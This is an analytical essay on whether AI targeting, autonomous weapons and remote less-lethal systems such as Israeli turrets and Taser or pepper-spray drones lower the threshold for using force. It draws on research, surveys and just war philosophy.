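Cooper said AI tools had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds. He also promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks DefenseScoop published. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that human approval could become a formality if officers just accept what the system recommends.

It is harder to say how many of the strikes happened because of AI. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first day's targets, which numbered more than 1,000, came from a list that Central Command had kept for a long time. Planners could have used AI to rank those targets, but they did not need it to find them. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, the *Washington Post* reported that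 Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets and given their coordinates. Both accounts could be right if the suggestions drew on the old list or came after the first day.

After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS explains that aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original target list was probably running out. Staff had to identify and confirm each new target and plan the attack. This fits the idea that the supply of targets limits the number of strikes, and suggests that even an army with Maven can run short of targets. But nobody knows how many targets the US would have struck without Maven. Other things had also changed since 2003, and once Iran's air defences were weak, US aircraft could drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each instead of firing missiles that cost about $3.5 million each.

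So far the pace has not produced a short war. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to most oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". If leaders made this mistake before the war, AI may have made attacking seem more promising than it was. But Feldstein said this after the war had gone badly, and his comment does not show what persuaded Trump to start it.

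### Has AI protected civilians?

The White House said all the targets in Iran were legitimate military ones, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings. The worst known case was the school in Minab, which the US hit after relying on outdated intelligence. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were blaming old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, as well as flawed intelligence, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

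These explanations are compatible. An old record was wrong, too few people were left to notice, and those who remained expected the software to catch mistakes. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could help because software may be better than tired analysts at the tedious work of comparing thousands of old records with recent satellite images. It would make identification more accurate without adding targets.

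The record is longer in Somalia, where the US tried out Maven early on. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This weakens the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer for civilians, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because Donald Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

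### Would autonomous weapons make wars more likely?

The evidence from Gaza, Iran and Somalia concerns strikes within campaigns that governments had already chosen to fight. There is no direct evidence that AI has led a government to start a war. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that AI decision support could change the thresholds of warfare, but this is a forecast. Claims about autonomous weapons mostly extrapolate from research on drones, which has found, for example, that US officers are more willing to launch a mission when no crew is at risk. This is reasonable because autonomous weapons also keep crews out of danger. But a drone's operator still decides whether to fire, and no drone experiment shows how leaders would act if the weapon made that decision itself.

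RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. The model suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. RAND, an American research organisation, published the study in July 2026, but it is a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, before the wars in Gaza and Iran.

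A much simpler calculation than the dissertation's illustrates all three with invented numbers. A state is considering an attack to win something worth 100. It multiplies that value by its chance of winning, subtracts the economic cost, adds any political gain from fighting, and attacks if the result is above zero.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Economic cost | Political gain | Expected result |
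|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons | 40% | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Better prospects of success | 55% | 50 | 0 | +5 |
| Cheaper war | 40% | 35 | 0 | +5 |
| More political gain | 40% | 50 | 15 | +5 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to make this state attack, because it was already close to attacking. A state that expected to lose 40 from a war would still stay at peace after any one of them. The RAND author concludes that none of the effects is guaranteed and that each would only marginally increase the incentive for US competitors to use force.

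The author advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chances of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. A rival that expects the US to defend the third country successfully has less reason to attack. In the table, better American weapons might lower the rival's chance of winning from 55 percent back to 40. But the first of the three effects also applies to the United States. Weapons that improve its chances in a defensive war could also make it readier to start a war, and a rival cannot easily tell which purpose they serve.

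In a survey that is also part of the dissertation, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in an imagined scenario. Moral arguments could influence their support most. This counts against the idea that the public will back a war more readily if robots do the fighting. The evidence is limited, though, because the survey could have missed a small effect and the Kremlin can start a war without much regard for opinion polls. Lin-Greenberg's two surveys of the American public had mixed results on drones.

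### What the public thinks of autonomous weapons

Most surveys on autonomous weapons ask whether people accept the weapons, not whether the weapons would make them support a war. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, according to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others.

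The result about enemies suggests that earlier American experiments did not inflate support by often using terrorists as targets, contrary to what critics suspected. People's sensitivity to mistakes also suggests that they object to these weapons partly for practical reasons, so support could grow if armies convinced the public that the software rarely misidentifies anyone.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the AI made more of the decisions, and it was lower for lethal uses. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. The strongest predictor of support for military AI in general was whether people thought AI was beneficial, followed by how readily they favoured military force. People who saw greater risks in AI also tended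 to support its military use more, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it.

Autonomy may also change who takes the blame when a strike goes wrong. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments in which Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths when the drone had more autonomy. An operator who expects less blame has less reason to hesitate. But governments could have more reason to hesitate if the public blames the leaders who bought the drone.

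### AI advice on whether to go to war

AI could also affect the decision whether to fight at all. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue in *Computer says, "war"* (2026) that governments will soon use AI more directly in these decisions. Intelligence agencies already use it to collect and analyse the information that leaders rely on, and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested AI tools for predicting enemy attacks.

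Erskine and Miller describe two ways this could happen. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine responds to an attack without waiting for anyone's approval. A system might answer a cyberattack, or two countries' autonomous submarines might react to each other until they exchanged fire. The government sets its threshold when it programs the response, and nobody can reconsider it in light of the crisis. The other way is a decision-support system that predicts what a rival will do or recommends a course of action.

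Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will defer to AI decision support, treating its output as a reasoned judgment and shedding responsibility for the result. They base this partly on the claim that language models only imitate reasoning, which becomes harder to defend as the models improve. But their concern about deference does not depend on that claim, because people may check a good adviser less carefully than a bad one, as with targeting software.

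Better advice from AI could prevent some wars. Renic (2026) accepts in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that leaders have a dismal record of judging their chances, and that anger, fear and the wish for revenge have driven many into reckless wars. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. A system that correctly predicted years of fighting might have made Vladimir Putin hesitate, if he had believed it.

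Renic nevertheless expects AI to create false confidence. Software can count tanks and budgets, but morale, luck and the will to fight are hard to measure and often decide wars. American officials in Vietnam relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and badly underestimated North Vietnam's determination. In the table above, if software estimated a leader's chance of winning at 55 percent when it was really 40, the leader would attack, just as with better weapons, but would still have only a 40 percent chance of winning.

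An accurate forecast can also mislead leaders if it addresses the wrong question. Renic thinks AI would surely have predicted NATO's quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011, and been right. But whether Libya would hold together afterwards was a separate question, and the country fell apart.

Renic thinks governments are more likely to use AI when planning limited force, such as a single missile strike or a commando raid, than when deciding on a full-scale war. The main risk of a limited strike is escalation. A precise-looking estimate that a raid has only a 5 percent chance of leading to war could reassure a leader who would have refused to take an unknown risk. Wars that grow out of limited strikes are rare and differ greatly from one another, so it would take many such raids to find out whether the estimate was accurate.

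## What changes when AI aims less-lethal weapons at people?

An officer who uses a Taser must get within a few metres of someone who might fight back. In 2022 the Israeli army began testing gun turrets in the occupied West Bank that remove this risk. Software tracks the target and aims, and a soldier inside a guard tower fires by remote control. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades (which disorient people with a loud bang) and sponge-tipped bullets.

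### The turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, reposted from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, describes a turret above a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers and Palestinian protesters have often clashed. By October 2022, two more turrets stood on a guard tower overlooking Al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank.

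*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a soldier picks out a person in the crowd, chooses the ammunition and can lock the gun onto a particular part of the body. The gun fires only after algorithms have allowed for distance, wind and velocity. Michal Mor, the chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a person always decides who is a legitimate target. If so, the gun is not an autonomous weapon system, although the press often calls it a robot.

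The army says the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, make them easier to supervise, and let them hit "less sensitive" parts of the body without hitting bystanders. Israel says this saves both Palestinian and Israeli lives. That is plausible, since a soldier out of reach of stones and firebombs has less reason to fire a rifle. But Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. There the turret was supporting soldiers on the ground, who were still exposed and had their rifles.

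Better aim also reduces harm much more with some ammunition than with others. Palestinians have lost eyes to sponge-tipped bullets, according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*, so where these bullets land matters a great deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 sponge rounds seriously injure ten people when fired by hand and two when fired by the turret. The army could then fire five times as many rounds before serious injuries returned to their old level. Tear gas, however, drifts into nearby houses even if the canister lands exactly where the soldier aimed. If the turret does not reduce the harm from each canister, every additional canister adds to the total harm.

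Residents of Al-Aroub complained most about the gas. They said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp and fired without warning. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper. In *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022), Abu Hishesh said that the canisters could reach the far end of the camp, and that a soldier who saw a little boy only had to press a button.

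These accounts come from only a few people, and soldiers also fire tear gas by hand. Even a clear rise in tear gas use would not prove that the turrets caused it, because 2022 was already the deadliest year in the West Bank since 2006, and more clashes would have led to more gas even without turrets.

The Hebron turret may also affect people it never fires at. Issa Amro, an activist who passes through the checkpoint daily, told ZNetwork that he fears each time that the gun is pointing at him, or at women and children. British police record each time an officer puts a Taser's red dot on someone. A gun mounted over a street that hundreds of people use could threaten far more people than an officer with a Taser, without anyone deciding to threaten a particular person or recording it.

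It is unclear what has become of the turrets. In June 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) referred to Smart Shooter turrets recently installed in Hebron and Bethlehem, which suggests that the army may have added a site. In October 2026 Israeli forces raided Hebron and fired tear gas while journalists were covering the raid, according to Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli forces fire tear gas, point lasers at journalists, raid office* (2026). Days later, troops fired a stun grenade to disperse a protest there, according to a Reuters report carried in Al-Monitor's *Palestinians protest against military demolitions in West Bank as Israelis vote* (2026). Soldiers also fire the turrets, so neither event shows whether the turrets still work.

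The army has said that the turrets will not fire live rounds, but this is a policy, and the technology would allow live fire. Smart Shooter also makes a remote-controlled station for an assault rifle, with automated target detection (Lappin, *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*). Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that automated weapons could reduce violence because they aim better and feel no emotion. He also thought that without international norms such systems would eventually use deadly force.

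### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board, a panel of 12 outside advisers, that it planned to build a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. It ruled out some uses early, including crowd control at protests, which the Israeli turrets are used for. It focused on the use it found most persuasive, replacing police firearms.

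The darts of the Taser 7, Axon's model at the time, reach at most 25 feet (about 7.5 metres), and officers usually have to be closer to hit reliably. Officers facing someone with a gun or a knife may therefore shoot with a gun from further away. A drone could carry the Taser to the person while the officers stayed back.

In the trial the board designed, the drone would not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the use of force complied with the rules. A person would have to decide on each use separately, so an officer could not, for example, instruct the drone to fire at everyone holding a gun. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the drone would record the whole incident.

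Even with these conditions, the board voted eight to four against the trial. The four supporters pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. The majority took that seriously but doubted that police would follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and courts rarely hold officers accountable for breaking them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and their quality varies widely, so a trial in a few well-run departments would reveal little about how the others would use the drone once Axon sold it widely.

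Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would be hidden in schools, and remote pilots would fly them with the help of camera networks. The board had never evaluated this plan. Nine of its members resigned, and Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem. Attackers often wear body armour, which can stop Taser darts, and a drone cannot open a closed classroom door. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the programme and told Police Magazine that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product".

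Axon continued to argue that armed drones could save lives. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports the company's estimate that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings. Axon did not explain its method when asked. The estimate assumes that a drone would have arrived in time and that its darts would have worked. It also leaves out any additional force police might use because they had drones. Still, if drones achieved only a tenth of the estimated reduction, more than 50 people a year would survive, which helps to explain why a third of the board wanted to try them.

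As of September 2023, Axon had no Taser drone for sale and, according to its most recent annual report, had not shipped any. It had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In November 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal that will make Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada. Axon says agencies using Skydio's system, which sends a drone ahead of officers, have cut their response times to urgent calls by up to 65 percent. Axon will therefore sell police both Tasers and drones that arrive before officers, although this does not show that it plans to combine them.

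### Drones over protests and in schools

Police and soldiers already use drones to drop irritants. The Israeli military began using a tear gas drone against demonstrators in Gaza in 2018, and Haaretz reported in 2021 that police were using such drones inside Israel. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers trying to march to Delhi. A drone can reach the middle of a crowd, where people may be peaceful and have nowhere to run. Friedman and colleagues warned that armed drones could cause a panic in which people are hurt or killed, even if the weapon does little damage.

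The idea of a school drone has returned in a different form. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes a drone called Campus Guardian Angel that can sound a siren, flash a strobe light, spray pepper gel and ram an attacker at 50 miles an hour (80 km/h). In July 2026 at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were getting the system (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters*, 2026). Teachers can activate the drones, which Mithril's pilots fly from Austin (CBS News, *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*, 2026). By October the system was at Deltona High School in Florida, where the company aimed to reach an attacker within 15 seconds (Roebuck, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, 2026). That is a design goal and doesn't establish how the drones would perform in a real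 attack.

A school that uses force against someone who is shooting children is not using it too readily, but shootings are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a company protects 1,000 schools, and in a given year one of them has a real attack and each has a one in ten chance of a false alarm. The company's pilots will answer about 100 false alarms that year. If they mistake an innocent person for the attacker in two of them, they will spray or ram two innocent people for the one gunman they confront.

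Many parents would accept that trade, because most people recover from pepper gel and a gunman may kill dozens. It would look much worse if schools began using the drones to break up fistfights. Friedman and colleagues cite research showing that schools often use surveillance to punish students for minor offences, and schools that already have drones could similarly start using them for lesser problems. Mithril's drones are too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

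### Reasons to fire sooner

The best evidence for a lower threshold concerns the operator's own safety and comes from Lin-Greenberg's survey of US military officers and Chicago's first years with Tasers on patrol. But the officers in the survey were considering a lethal attack, and the police in Chicago were standing next to the people they shocked. A direct test of the turrets or the drones would have to combine distance with a less-lethal weapon.

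Distance might also change how operators see people. The board worried that figures on a screen would seem less human, and that an operator who shares the decision with a team would feel less responsible. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Record that the control panel "felt a little bit too much like a gaming platform" (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*). The board was arguing by analogy with military drones, whose crews may watch one person for hours, whereas a soldier looking at a crowd of stone-throwers may have only seconds.

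Soldiers who have been firing gas for three hours may want to stop, but a machine doesn't get tired. In Al-Aroub, a soldier still had to choose each target, so human attention limited how often the turret could fire. Software that finds targets by itself would loosen that limit, as would letting one person control several turrets. Mithril's pilots already cover schools in three states from a single office. Nobody has measured whether either change makes people use more force.

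Minor injuries are also easy to overlook. If gas leaves a family coughing all evening behind closed windows, there are no spent darts to count, and the family probably won't file a complaint, especially with the army that fired the gas. Chicago's force reports had a similar gap. The claim that operators use more force because nobody counts it is reasonable but untested.

### Reasons to wait

An operator who is in no danger can wait, talk through a loudspeaker or let the person leave. The law could encourage this restraint. American courts judge police use of force partly from the viewpoint of officers at the scene, who may reasonably fear for their lives. A remote operator has no such fear, so Friedman and colleagues suggest that departments may need different rules for force at a distance.

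A 2016 police killing in Dallas shows that distance can also make killing easier. Police negotiated for hours with a gunman suspected of killing five officers, then killed him with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said other options would have put officers in grave danger. A robot with a Taser might have taken the man alive, which is the best argument for Axon's idea. But the robot that police used to kill him had already removed the danger of approaching him.

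Video could discourage careless force if someone outside the chain of command watches it. The Israeli army says remote firing improves supervision, but a commander who wants more gas fired will not use the footage to restrain anyone. This is why the board wanted the public to see video of each incident and researchers to receive data on how often police used force.

Software could also enforce limits on aim. The Israeli turret can lock onto a leg, but the army describes this as an option for soldiers, and the same function could lock onto a face. An enforced limit would stop the gun from firing a sponge round when someone's head is in the way. The board's supervisor lock also prevents the shot instead of relying on punishment afterwards. Limits on aim could reduce eye injuries from sponge rounds but would do little about gas.

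No one has tested any of these restraints on a remote less-lethal weapon. If the Israeli army keeps ammunition records by location, it could test the effect of its turrets by comparing the change in gas and sponge rounds fired at Al-Aroub with the change at a similar camp that had no turret. Ba and Grogger compared Chicago's patrol officers with its sergeants in much the same way. The comparison would also have to include rifle fire, because the claim that the turrets save lives depends on soldiers firing fewer live rounds.

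## Is a lower threshold for using force always worse?

Holding back from using force can get people killed, though most of the worry about drones, Tasers and armed AI rests on the assumption that using force more often is bad. If a government lets a massacre continue because it doesn't want to lose soldiers, its threshold for using force is arguably too high, and a weapon that lowered it might save people.

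### Rescues that governments refuse to attempt

In 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, and no outside power stepped in. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, blames the inaction on the deaths of nineteen US servicemen during a peacekeeping mission in Somalia the year before. Bill Clinton, then president, later said that intervention could have saved about 300,000 people. Wood argues that autonomous weapons would remove the fear of casualties as an obstacle, because a government could send them without risking its own soldiers.

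Di Nucci's *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* discusses Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu's version of this argument, which is about drones. He accepts that a lower threshold can be good when it makes a rescue possible. But he thinks the harder question is whether it is good overall, since the same drones also make other wars easier.

The effect of a lower threshold depends heavily on the mix of wars it adds. To take invented numbers, suppose a weapon that makes force easier to use leads to 16 additional wars. Fifteen of them kill 20,000 people each, and the other is a rescue that saves 300,000, so the deaths equal the lives saved. Defenders of a lower threshold therefore don't need most of the added wars to be just, provided that a few of them stop killing on the scale of Rwanda.

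The record so far gives little support to the idea that a lower threshold would lead to more humanitarian interventions. Wood lists Darfur, Sri Lanka, Myanmar and South Sudan among the places where mass killing brought little outside response. The United States already had armed drones when those killings took place. Wood expects the wars that autonomous weapons make more likely to be almost exclusively humanitarian, yet governments with armed drones have mostly used them against rebels and terrorists. One exception came in August 2014, when US jets and drones struck Islamic State fighters who were attacking Yazidi civilians near Mount Sinjar in Iraq. But the US also sent pilots, so drones were probably not the deciding factor.

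Drones may also be poorly suited to this task. Many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes and lived among their victims. A drone could have destroyed a roadblock, but people on the ground would still have had to shelter those who got through.

Di Nucci doubts that governments choose drones mainly to protect their soldiers. In a 2013 speech, Obama defended drone strikes in Pakistan partly by warning that sending troops would make the US look like an occupying army. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to report on and are subject to different legal procedures. If governments choose drones mainly for these reasons, drones make it easier to kill discreetly without making governments more willing to rescue strangers.

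This reading rests largely on one speech, and Di Nucci concedes that a president's public reasons may not be the real ones. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey did care about the risk to US forces. The two motives are hard to separate, since the Trump administration cited its operators' safety as a reason to avoid a vote in Congress on its boat strikes.

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, argues more broadly that Western governments are too hesitant to confront aggression and terrorism, and should welcome weapons that make intervention cheaper and more precise. But dozens of states now have armed drones, so such weapons are not limited to defenders of international order, which weakens the argument. The essay also suggests reconsidering the immunity of civilian resources, and gives Iran's banking system and stock market as possible targets.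 Paralysing a bank may well kill fewer people than a battle, but the essay has moved from arguing for more precise attacks to arguing for a longer list of targets, which is what critics of precision fear.

### Battlefield medicine and body armour

The objection that reducing a country's losses in war leads to more wars applies to much more than drones. *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (Ord 2014) gives the example of battlefield medicine. Ambulances and blood transfusions save wounded soldiers, so a country that uses them loses fewer soldiers in war. If lower losses make governments more willing to fight, battlefield medicine has probably caused wars.

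Wood makes the same point about body armour, crediting the philosopher Bradley Strawser, and uses it to reject the objection. He argues that anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on this ground must also oppose almost every part of modern warfare. Ord, by contrast, thinks the reasoning is good. He says he does not know whether medicine's benefits outweigh the additional wars, and he worries that people look for hidden harms only in technologies that already seem sinister.

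Another invented example shows why the concern about medicine is not absurd. Suppose each of a country's wars kills 1,000 of its own soldiers and 9,000 other people. Better medicine saves 400 of the soldiers, so each war now kills 9,600 people. Total deaths return to their old level if the country fights just over 4 percent more wars. If an innovation instead cut deaths on every side by 40 percent, the country would have to fight 67 percent more wars to reach the old level. Whether an innovation protects only its owner therefore matters more than whether it is a weapon.

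Few people would say that armies should leave their wounded to die, even if saving them makes governments more willing to go to war. A medic can see the person who needs help, while the additional wars are a guess, and withholding treatment would use soldiers' deaths to deter their own government from war. Strawser argues that armies likewise have a duty to use drones rather than expose pilots to needless danger. That is plausible for strikes that an air force would carry out anyway, but it gives no reason to carry out additional ones.

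Ord qualifies the objection by arguing that fewer deaths on one side are good in themselves, that some wars are worth fighting, and that a military advantage may not last. Once rivals have the same weapon, each side may lose as much in a war as it did before. This has partly happened with drones, though they remain a cheap way to attack rebels without air defences.

A country can also deliberately make war more painful. George Orwell argued in 1944 that sparing civilians had helped make modern war possible, because people supported wars that did not reach them. Few would accept bombing cities as a way to discourage war. Ord's other example is conscription, which gives politicians a reason to hesitate by putting their own children at risk. Conscription has serious drawbacks, but the burden falls on the country that decides to go to war.

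### Do armed drones make their owners safer?

Additional strikes could also be worth their harm if they prevent worse violence. The broadest evidence is Schwartz and colleagues' study of all 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019, which linked the drones to large falls in terrorism. Eleven of those countries had carried out strikes. The study controlled for differences such as civil war, income, type of government and terrorism in neighbouring countries.

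Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) suggest in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* that drones could reduce terrorism by making militants travel and communicate less for fear of a strike, and by killing people with rare skills, such as bomb makers. This counts against Di Nucci's worst case, in which drones make war easier while provoking terrorism against the civilians of the country that owns them.

There are two reasons for caution. Governments often buy drones when terrorism is bad, so terrorism might have fallen without them. The researchers also counted terrorism only inside the countries that own drones, so a bombing in Lahore provoked by an American strike would not count against American drones.

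Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, studied whether 420 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 led to terrorist attacks. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the US may strike when it expects an attack. They therefore used wind gusts as a somewhat random influence on when strikes happened. Drones carry out fewer strikes on gusty days, and gusts should not otherwise affect terrorists' plans. They estimate that the strikes caused 16 percent of terrorist attacks in Pakistan, and that these attacks killed 2,964 people, or about seven per strike. Protests against the US and online searches for jihad also increased.

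*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* reports the opposite for the area the drones covered. The US programme was associated with nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month there, compared with about 21 a month the year before. Militants' fear of strikes explained much of the drop. Both findings could be right if militants in that area lay low while others attacked elsewhere, which would fit Gartzke and Walsh's evidence of more attacks in Pakistani cities.

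Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, concludes from the available research that strikes reduce nearby terrorist attacks for up to four weeks, unless more strikes follow. If so, a government that wants to keep this benefit has to keep striking. Regan also finds that killing al-Qaeda's leaders has not reduced the group's attacks worldwide, and that strikes cause resentment but have not clearly brought terrorist groups more recruits.

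Death counts also leave out other harm. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that US drone strikes in Yemen from 2010 to 2012 displaced an average of 5 percent of the people nearby, even when no civilians died. A defense of a lower threshold also has to justify the additional strikes it would allow, but none of these studies separates additional strikes from those that replaced other attacks.

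### Would robot armies bring fewer wars?

In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović predicts that autonomous weapons will lead to fewer and less deadly wars. He expects all the major powers to have them, because much of the research is public and espionage is common. If two such powers fought, they would send machines instead of people, and the battle would achieve very little. If only one side had the machines, the other would be "nothing short of insane" to fight. He admits that an occupation without resistance would be bad, but thinks the weaker side would have lost anyway, and with more deaths.

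Recent wars count against both predictions. Russia and Ukraine use drones constantly, but soldiers still hold the trenches. A government whose machines had lost would probably send people next. Weaker sides also fight and sometimes do well. Ukraine did not collapse in 2022, and the Taliban outlasted an opponent that controlled the air. If Arandjelović were right about surrender, a strong state could take territory without a battle, which would look like peace in a count of wars. He expects concern for its reputation to restrain such a state, but that concern did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

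### Can a weapon make going to war unjust?

Philosophers in the just war tradition usually hold that a government may go to war only if it has a just cause and the authority to decide, the harm is in proportion to the good it expects, and war is the last resort. Critics of autonomous weapons appeal to the last two conditions. They expect leaders to see a war with few casualties as proportionate, and to start one before trying the alternatives.

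Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, a paper sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, reject both objections as they stand. They argue that nobody can add up the harm of a future series of wars, since the length and severity of each war affect the next. They also accuse both critics and supporters of confusing proportionality with precision. Precision is a property of a weapon, while proportionality compares the harm of a whole war with its purpose, so a war fought with perfectly accurate missiles can still be disproportionate.

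On last resort, they reply that the duty stays the same whatever weapons a leader has. A leader who attacks without seriously considering alternatives acts unjustly, and the fault is the leader's. This is right about blame, but a government deciding what to buy also needs to know how leaders are likely to behave. Speed limits apply to every car, and it is still reasonable to expect more speeding from faster ones. Future wars are hard to predict, which also weakens the promise that autonomous weapons will reduce harm.

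Blanchard and Taddeo do not claim that their argument makes these weapons acceptable. They accept that technology can influence a leader's judgement about whether war is a last resort. That judgement leaves room for error, because leaders do not have to try every alternative, only to consider whether one has a good chance of avoiding war. When an attack looks quick and safe, leaders may judge slow negotiations hopeless sooner, much as they could judge a risky capture unfeasible because they have armed drones.

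### Robots that need not kill

Defenders of lethal autonomous weapons say a robot aims better than a soldier, never panics, and can move closer to check a target because it has no life to lose. Wood grants all of this in an earlier paper, *The Problem with Killer Robots*, and concludes that such a robot should not kill. The law of armed conflict bans weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". An army defeats enemy soldiers by putting them out of action, so if a robot can reliably do that with a bullet through the knee, killing them is unnecessary. Governments usually treat insurgents as criminals, so Wood thinks robots should help arrest them.

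When only lethal force would work, the robot could ask a person for permission to use it. Wood therefore supports autonomous weapons that are not designed to kill. He cites the engineer John Canning's dream of a machine that takes an enemy's rifle and saws it in half.

Some lawyers would reply that soldiers may kill enemy fighters simply because they are fighters. Wood answers that the rules for weapons are separate, and that a state must show that a new weapon's lethality brings a real military advantage. That may not be difficult, since a fighter with a shattered knee can still fly a drone. A leg wound can also kill within minutes, and many armed drones fire missiles, which nobody can aim at a knee.

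Wood's safeguard is weaker than it appears because he would let operators give blanket permission for lethal force in advance. A commander who did this before every mission would turn the machines back into killer robots. Axon's ethics board avoided this problem in its design for a Taser drone trial by requiring a person to decide on each use.

The argument also addresses how a robot should fight, but not how often governments would send it. A machine that could seize people almost unharmed would be the ideal less-lethal weapon, and perhaps the easiest to overuse. Wood considers a tyranny that uses robots to round up dissidents for sham trials. He replies that this is no worse than attacking and killing them, and may be better, since outside groups can monitor a trial more easily than a battle. That is true of dissidents the regime would otherwise have killed. But without robots, the regime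 might have left many others alone because it had too few police to arrest them, and those people would be worse off.

### Rules for force short of war

Some philosophers want a separate set of rules, called *jus ad vim*, for limited force. Koch (2024), in *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold of War?*, traces the idea to Walzer. Terrorist violence is often too limited to count as an armed conflict, so the stricter human rights rules apply, and Walzer thought this left states with too few ways to fight terrorism.

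The political scientist Daniel Brunstetter developed the suggestion into a theory in 2021. His examples of limited force include drone strikes, no-fly zones and the 2017 and 2018 air strikes on Syria that followed the use of chemical weapons. He adapts the conditions for a just war and adds that limited force must have a reasonably low risk of escalating into war.

Koch objects that Brunstetter does not define escalation, and suspects that the theory amounts to a right of the strong. The added condition on escalation does seem to favor strong states. A strike on a village is unlikely to start a war if the country cannot hit back, while the same strike on a nuclear power would be reckless, even if it killed as many people. Hundreds of American strikes in Pakistan would probably pass this test.

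Koch also worries about what follows a limited attack. It is usually meant to make an enemy stop doing something, such as using poison gas, so the enemy survives and the drones stay overhead. The next violation brings another strike, and neither side has to make peace. He would prefer technologically superior states to limit themselves largely to defence against direct attacks.

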